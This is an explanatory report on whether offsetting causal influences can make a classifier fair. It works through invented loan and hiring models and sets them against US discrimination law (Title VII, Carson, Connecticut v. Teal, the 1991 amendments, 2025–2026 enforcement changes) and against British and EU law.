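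A fair test of cancellation needs two unjustified influences. In the bookkeeping case, a woman loses five points through gaps in her work history and gains five for being a woman. Without either influence of sex, her score would be the same. The women at the startup differ because they would earn more than men without the bias. The shopkeeper's customer is more like the bookkeeper, and her case suggests that a person can be wronged without ending up worse off. But the shopkeeper took her money before he returned any, while the classifier adds up all its points before anyone acts on them. Whether the analogy holds depends on whether a deduction inside a calculation already counts as doing something to a person.

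### Objecting to a component

An applicant could accept that her score is unaffected and still object to how the bank reached it. Perhaps nobody should judge her by whether her neighbours repay their loans. Fazelpour and Lipton use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between comparative and non-comparative injustice, which gives a basis for this complaint. A judge who refuses parole to every defendant, whatever the facts, treats them all equally but denies each of them a proper hearing, and we can see that this is wrong without comparing one defendant with another.

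If the bank's use of neighbourhoods is unjust in this way, no number of points from the counselling programme can make it just. But a white applicant in the same street has the same complaint, so it isn't a complaint about race. A path-by-path test wouldn't reliably detect the injustice either, since it would pass the judge in the parole example, where there is no path from race to the decision. The argument supports a separate rule about which evidence a bank may use.

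The objection is harder to answer when the component refers to the protected attribute itself. If a classifier takes five points off for a woman's name and adds five for a women's sports club, it has still marked her down for being a woman, and she may find that insulting even though the two cancel out. Weinberger's account of Kohler-Hausmann's position helps explain why. On that view, the question in discrimination is always whether someone was treated differently in an illegitimate way, and a value-neutral counterfactual cannot answer it. If so, neither a net effect of zero nor a nonzero effect along one path is enough to establish whether the employer discriminated.

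Lily Hu, who wrote the Phenomenal World essay about Jamal and Greg, thinks people label paths unfair to match verdicts they have already reached. She would rather start by asking what outcomes a racially just procedure should produce. Her argument applies equally to the list of allowed variables, so it doesn't favor the aggregate criterion.

### Cancellation can fail when the population changes

Two influences that cancel exactly may stop doing so. In the table, one coefficient of the original loan model changes at a time, while the bank keeps its scoring rule R = S − 2N + 3P.

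| Change in the population | Through the neighbourhood | Through the programme | Net unmediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| Race raises the default rate by 4 instead of 3 | −8 | +6 | −2 |
| Race raises the default rate by 2 instead of 3 | −4 | +6 | +2 |
| Race raises the programme record by 1 instead of 2 | −6 | +3 | −3 |

If race raises the default rate by α and the programme record by β, the net effect is −2α + 3β, which is zero only when α is 1.5 times β. A bank that scored on salary alone would have a net effect of zero whatever the values of α and β.

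Weinberger notes that the contraceptive pill's effects on thrombosis might likewise cancel in a whole population but not in subpopulations with different background factors. In the bank example, race might raise the default rate by two in one city and by four in another. If each city has the same number of applicants, the average net effect is zero, but minority applicants gain two points in the first city and lose two in the second.

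This problem also affects real corrections. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* studied 156,526 people in the UK Biobank and 3,367 in an American health survey, none of them with recent respiratory symptoms or a history of smoking or lung disease. After adjusting for age and sex, it found a difference of −445 millilitres for people of other or unknown race in the British data and −695 in the American data. A correction based on the British figure would leave 250 millilitres uncorrected in the American group. The category probably covers different mixtures of people in the two countries, which is also a reason to distrust a single correction.

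Defenders of the aggregate criterion can reply that every fairness test describes one population at one time. A bank that passes a path-by-path test because race does not affect its applicants' education will fail if race begins to affect it. But that failure requires a new influence, whereas exact cancellation ends when one existing influence changes in strength and the other does not. Retesting is a better answer, provided that the auditor retests often enough and the bank then changes its classifier's weights.

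The separate effects help in judging how often to retest. In the loan model, their sizes add up to 6 + 6 = 12 points. If each could change by 10%, the net effect could reach 1.2 points in either direction. For a bank with a tenth of those weights on N and P, it could reach only 0.12 points. The town where N1 and N2 cancel faces a similar risk, since the expensive loans could spread while the savings clubs stayed the same. Only the detailed graph shows this risk, although the simple one is also accurate today.

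### A prejudiced rule with a bonus attached

Suppose a bank manager who dislikes a minority subtracts six points from its members' loan scores. To pass the audit, he adds six points for speaking the minority's language at home. Neither rule has anything to do with repaying loans. If every member speaks the language at home and nobody else does, the net effect is zero for everyone. This example, also invented for this report, is an objection to any test that would certify the manager's scoring as fair.

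One answer is that the employer's prejudice has become harmless because the bonus offsets it, and if some members of the group don't speak the language, he will fail the version of the criterion that protects individuals. This is true on the day of the audit, but he can withdraw the bonus whenever he likes and has an obvious motive to do so. The net effect can't distinguish him from an employer who subtracts an interviewer's known error, because it is zero in both cases, though anyone who inspected the reasons for each rule would see the difference.

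### Positions in between

These arguments are compatible with views that accept some cancellation. One such view lets influences offset each other within a person but not between people. It follows naturally from the idea that the decision is what matters, because a gain to one applicant does not benefit another. Published definitions don't always make this distinction. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* gives two definitions in which the direct effect must be zero for every individual, but the effect along unfair paths must be zero only on average.

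Records of decisions may not show whether this stricter requirement is met. *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives a second set of equations for the startup, in which men's performance is −1 − U_W instead of −1 + U_W. Because U_W is symmetric around zero, the records look the same. But a woman whose U_W is 1 would earn two units less as a man, and a woman whose U_W is −1 would earn two units more, so the effects no longer cancel within each person, only across people. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, when there are mediators, observational data cannot in general determine such individual effects, even if the full causal graph is known.

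A narrower view accepts cancellation only when one influence corrects an error that the other carries. Suppose a test measures skill T with an error e that depends on the attribute:

X = T + eA

An employer who gives the test a weight of w may subtract only weA, which leaves wT. If skill differs between the groups, the corrected scores will still differ. The aggregate criterion would forbid this difference if no variables were allowed, but the corrected score passes when T is an allowed variable. This position, also constructed for this report, is therefore close to the aggregate criterion with the true quantity held fixed, but it also requires each offset to match a known error.

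| Case | Accepts cancellation only within a person | Accepts only the correction of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Interview score minus the interviewers' bias | Accepts | Accepts |
| Original loan model | Accepts | Rejects |
| Counselling places allotted by lottery | Rejects | Rejects |
| Manager's language bonus | Accepts | Rejects |

The narrower view is more plausible in the manager's case. On this view, the evenings spent in counselling matter because they don't correct any error in the default rate. But the view is hard to apply, because someone has to estimate e. That requires a better measure of skill than the test, and an employer who had one might not need the test.

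A third possibility is to treat the aggregate test as necessary but not sufficient. The manager's bonus and the fragile loan model are good reasons to deny that it is sufficient. Whether it is necessary is also disputable. The bank that approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity fails the test once salary is allowed, though it refuses no actual applicant. A supporter of affirmative action may also want a bonus larger than the bias it offsets. Fazelpour and Lipton's criticism of symmetric metrics applies here, because requiring an effect of exactly zero treats an advantage to a historically excluded group the same as an advantage to anyone else.

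Anyone who adopts this position also has to say what other tests the classifier must pass. Requiring every path to have no effect would bring back the path-by-path criterion. A milder option would be to require the bank to justify each large influence and to limit the influences' combined size. A limit of four points would reject the loan model, where the combined size is twelve, and accept the corrected interview score, where it is two. But splitting N into N1 and N2 raises the combined size from 0 to 12 even though the bank has changed nothing, so the regulator would have to decide which variables to count separately before setting the limit.

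## What discrimination law says about offsetting influences

American employers often choose people in several steps, so courts have had to decide whether to judge each step or only the final result. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main statute, forbids employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer commits disparate treatment by treating someone worse because of one of these characteristics. Disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, requires no such motive. Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out a disproportionate number of Black workers, and the company had not shown that they measured anything necessary for the jobs.

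### The same action, whatever the employee's race

The ruling Pearl used as his guide, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation*, is a 1996 federal appeals decision about disparate treatment. A white supervisor dismissed Cathy Carson, who was also white, and another white employee replaced her. Carson argued that a Black co-worker was more to blame for friction in the department and should have been dismissed instead. The court said the central question was whether the employer would have done the same if the employee's race had been different and "everything else had remained the same". The company said it dismissed Carson because she was a mediocre worker who could not get along with her colleagues, and she lost because she had too little evidence that the real reason was race.

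Pearl calls his natural direct effect a literal translation of this test, with all of the person's other attributes fixed. The aggregate criterion can give a different result. The woman in the bookkeeping case loses five points through gaps in her work history and gains five for her sex. Suppose she clears the cutoff by two points. A man with the same certificate and the same gaps would score five points less and miss it, so he has a complaint under *Carson*. The classifier still passes under the aggregate criterion, because the gaps are allowed to change along with sex.

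*Carson* allows direct influences to offset each other. If one manager took five points off every woman and another added five, each woman would get the same score as an otherwise identical man, so the employer would have taken the same action had she been a man. The prejudiced manager who subtracts six points for race and adds six for speaking a minority language would fare worse under *Carson* if he were hiring instead of lending. The comparison changes the applicant's race but keeps their language fixed, so the language bonus doesn't cancel the race deduction. Any applicant who lost six points for race and missed a job by less than that could complain.

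The court also rejected offsetting harm to one person with a benefit to another. It imagined an employer who keeps Black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of the staff, but keeps white workers who rank in the top half. A Black worker at the 60th percentile loses his job while white workers of the same rank keep theirs. The employer cannot undo this by hiring another Black worker later.

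### A balanced result and a biased test

The Supreme Court had decided a real case of this kind in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a state welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To become permanent, they had to pass a written test, and all four failed. They sued, arguing that the test excluded a disproportionate number of Black candidates and was unrelated to the job.

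About a month before the trial, the state promoted 46 of the people who had passed. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, a description the state disputed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
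| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) |
| Promoted, as a share of those who took the test | 22.9% | 13.5% |

Black candidates passed the test at 68% of the rate of white candidates. Federal guidelines generally treated anything below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. But the later stage more than offset the test's disparity, and Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" result was a complete defence.

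The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII mainly protects the individual employee, not the minority group as a whole. Promoting eleven other Black candidates did not help the four who had failed. He cited an earlier case in which an employer would not hire women with preschool children. The employer lost even though women held 75 to 80% of the jobs.

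In each of these cases, some members of a group gained while others lost. *Teal* is therefore strong authority against offsetting one person's loss with another's gain, but it does not settle cases where both influences act on the same person. If the state had given every Black candidate enough points to offset a defect in the test, the test would not have shut any of them out. But Brennan treated losing the opportunity to compete as an injury in itself, whether or not the candidate would have won promotion. That favours judging each part of the selection process separately, at least when one part can end an application.

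Brennan also acknowledged that one clause of Title VII, which forbids refusing to hire someone because of race, might on its own have supported looking only at the overall result. He relied on a second clause, which forbids practices that tend to deprive any individual of employment opportunities. Federal agencies, by contrast, did not usually take enforcement action against one component of a selection process if the whole process had no adverse impact, but they said that a rejected candidate could still sue.

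Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, thought that since the plaintiffs had used group figures to prove their case, the state should be free to use them in its defense. He warned that employers might abandon tests or adopt simple quotas.

Powell also pointed out that an employer might avoid liability by combining the test result with other factors in a single decision. Even on the majority's reasoning, he argued, there would then be no disparate impact unless the final decisions had one. Connecticut could have used this method to promote far fewer Black candidates without liability, and Powell doubted that the majority meant to encourage that. His footnote has no legal force, but a classifier works in the way he described, using a test score that would once have ended someone's application as one input among many.

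### Three provisions from 1991

Congress amended Title VII in 1991, and three of the resulting provisions, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42*, bear on cancellation.

Someone who alleges disparate impact must show that each particular practice they challenge causes a disparate impact, which resembles a path-by-path test. If they can show that the elements of the decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", they may treat the whole process as a single practice, which resembles an aggregate test.

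A practice only loosely resembles a path, because it is a step in the employer's procedure rather than a chain of causes. One test might contain some questions that favour women and others that favour men, and only their combined effect would count under the rule. Disparate impact also depends on comparing the results of groups, not on what would happen if one person's attribute changed. An employer who marked down everyone from a minority-faith school would therefore have to justify doing so, even though changing an applicant's own religion would not change which school they had attended.

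Suppose an employer uses the loan model's formula, R = S − 2N + 3P, to hire people. An unsuccessful minority applicant would want to challenge the neighbourhood default rate N alone, and the employer would want to defend the whole score. The provision does not define a practice precisely enough to settle which of them is right. The applicant has a reasonable argument because the weight on N is visible in the formula. If the model were a neural network, she might have to rely on the exception, and the gain through P would then count against her. This would give employers a reason to prefer models whose components are hard to separate. She could reply that an expert can rerun even an opaque model without N.

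The second provision forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race or sex. In the U.S. Supreme Court transcript of the *Teal* argument, a Justice asks Connecticut's lawyer about a test with a pass mark of 75 for Black candidates and 65 for white ones, followed by balanced hiring. Since 1991, using different pass marks in this way has been unlawful in itself.

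The same is true of Dutta and colleagues' employer, who subtracts a known bias from the coding scores of one sex. The provision has no exception for a correction that leaves scores reflecting only ability. It is the closest Title VII comes to a path-by-path criterion, since it forbids direct use of the attribute regardless of what that use cancels. But it covers only tests, and an employer could dispute whether an ordinary interview is one. It also does not clearly apply to a classifier trained to keep the attribute's net effect small, if the finished classifier scores everyone by the same rule without using their race or sex.

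Under the third provision, an employer is liable if race or sex was a **motivating factor** for any employment practice, even if other factors also motivated it. In the example, the manager who marks women down has let sex motivate his scoring, and his colleague's bonus does not change that. Under Title VII, the net result can still affect the remedy. If the employer shows that it would have taken the same action without the forbidden motive, a court may order it to stop and to pay legal fees, but may not award damages or the job.

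This provision resembles the tests that look for an arrow of any strength from the attribute to the decision, but it concerns the employer's reasons. It does not apply when race lowers an applicant's score through her neighbourhood without being anyone's reason for using neighbourhoods.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact liability. In April 2025, the president ordered agencies to give such claims low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

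The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) went further. This opinion, which the Justice Department issued on 9 June, concludes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has been enforcing an unconstitutional reading of the statute. It would limit disparate impact to practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination, in three ways:

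- An employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and ordinary requirements such as aptitude tests are presumptively job-related.
- The plaintiff must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that outside factors did not.
- The plaintiff must also identify an alternative that would work equally well and have less impact.

The first limit would make almost every useful predictor an allowed variable.

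The opinion is strictest about deliberate cancellation. It holds that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, which lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. In the Justice Department's view, an employer who added a second input to cancel the racial effect of the first would be discriminating intentionally, but one who used the same formula without that purpose would not. Connecticut's pass mark would also be suspect, because the state had apparently set it at 65 to reduce the racial gap.

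The EEOC has followed the opinion. It rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective 6 July 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on them as a defense. The guidelines on selection procedures, which contain the 80% rule and the agencies' bottom-line policy, may be rescinded next. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has reached the White House for review, and the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

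The DOJ opinion does not repeal Title VII, and courts do not have to follow it. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law. Morenoff (2026) admires its constitutional analysis but thinks it fails to fit the statute's text. An employer who relies on the opinion could therefore still lose to a rejected applicant under *Teal*.

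### Britain and the European Union

British law similarly distinguishes two kinds of discrimination but puts less weight on motive. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, explain that direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic, whatever the employer intended. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral "provision, criterion or practice" puts people with the characteristic at a particular disadvantage. EU law is broadly the same because the two systems developed together while Britain was a member.

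Removing sex from a model's inputs does not rule out direct discrimination, because British courts also count the use of an exact proxy, such as pregnancy or a state retirement age that differs between men and women. This limits how far an employer can recast a direct influence as an indirect one. The proxy rule might also help the manager with the language bonus. If everyone in the minority speaks the language at home and nobody else does, the language is an exact proxy for membership, and he could argue that his two rules together treat nobody less favourably. A tribunal might well answer that each rule is a separate act of discrimination.

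Britain has no general ban on considering a protected characteristic, so an employer who subtracts a known bias from men's test scores has an argument unavailable in the United States. The employer can say that a man and a woman with the same raw score differ in ability, and that the correction treats equally able people alike. The man can reply that he lost a point for being a man. Sargeant and Magnusson find no British guidance on using protected attributes in automated decisions, but they stress that direct discrimination is unlawful even when it reflects a true difference between groups.

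Until 2012, European insurers could set premiums by sex if the statistics supported it. The European Court of Justice ended this by ruling that using sex as a risk factor should not lead to different premiums. In Kusner and colleagues' example, an insurer satisfies counterfactual fairness by giving race a weight that cancels its influence through car colour. An insurer who did the same with sex would charge different premiums to a man and a woman with identical cars, which the ruling forbids.

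Indirect discrimination is easier to prove in Britain than disparate impact is in the United States. The claimant does not have to explain why a rule disadvantages the group, and the rule need not disadvantage every member. Since 2024, people outside the group who suffer the same disadvantage can also sue. So a white applicant who lost points because of the same neighbourhood default rate could bring a claim about race, even though changing his race would not change his score. A single input could plausibly count as a "criterion". If so, the employer would not automatically be protected by showing that other inputs offset the disadvantage in the total score.

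A British employer can defend an indirectly discriminatory rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and EU directives require the means to be appropriate and necessary. Direct discrimination has no such general defence, except for age. Proportionality is a stricter standard than the Justice Department's, under which a practice need only be rational or helpful. A regulator who relied on the law to decide which variables to allow would therefore allow fewer in Europe.

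### Which corrections would be lawful

The table applies these rules to employers. Where no court has ruled on the exact question, the entries are predictions.

| Correction | United States | Britain and the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a known bias from one group's test scores | Unlawful | Doubtful and untested |
| Removing the bias from the test itself, for everyone | Lawful, but open to challenge if the aim is racial balance | Lawful |
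| Using two neutral inputs that happen to offset each other | Lawful if each is job-related | Lawful if each is justified |
| Adding points for race or sex to offset other disadvantages | Almost always unlawful | Unlawful as a general rule |
| Favouring some members of a group to make up for excluding others | No defence | Probably no defence |

Rewriting biased questions before anyone takes the test (the second row) is the safest option for an employer who wants to correct an error. It changes no one's score by race or sex, and the corrected test has no bias left to cancel. But it doesn't fix scores the employer already has, and *Ricci* makes it risky to discard those after seeing which group did better.

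The fourth row has narrow exceptions. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary affirmative-action plans by private employers. The Court has not overruled that decision, although the Justice Department now argues that employers may use race only to remedy specific past discrimination. British law lets an employer prefer a candidate from an under-represented group over someone equally well qualified, but the employer may not routinely give candidates from that group a bonus.

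The rules differ outside employment. American lenders may not consider race when they assess an applicant, so the bank could not correct its scores for race. Its existing formula uses only neutral inputs and does not break that rule. An American college can no longer add four points for race to offset a biased admissions test, because the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions of that kind in 2023. Courts have the least freedom to make such corrections. If an American court weighted eyewitness testimony by the defendant's race, as Di Bello and colleagues propose, that would be a racial classification by the government, so it would have to survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, even if every innocent defendant faced the same risk of conviction.
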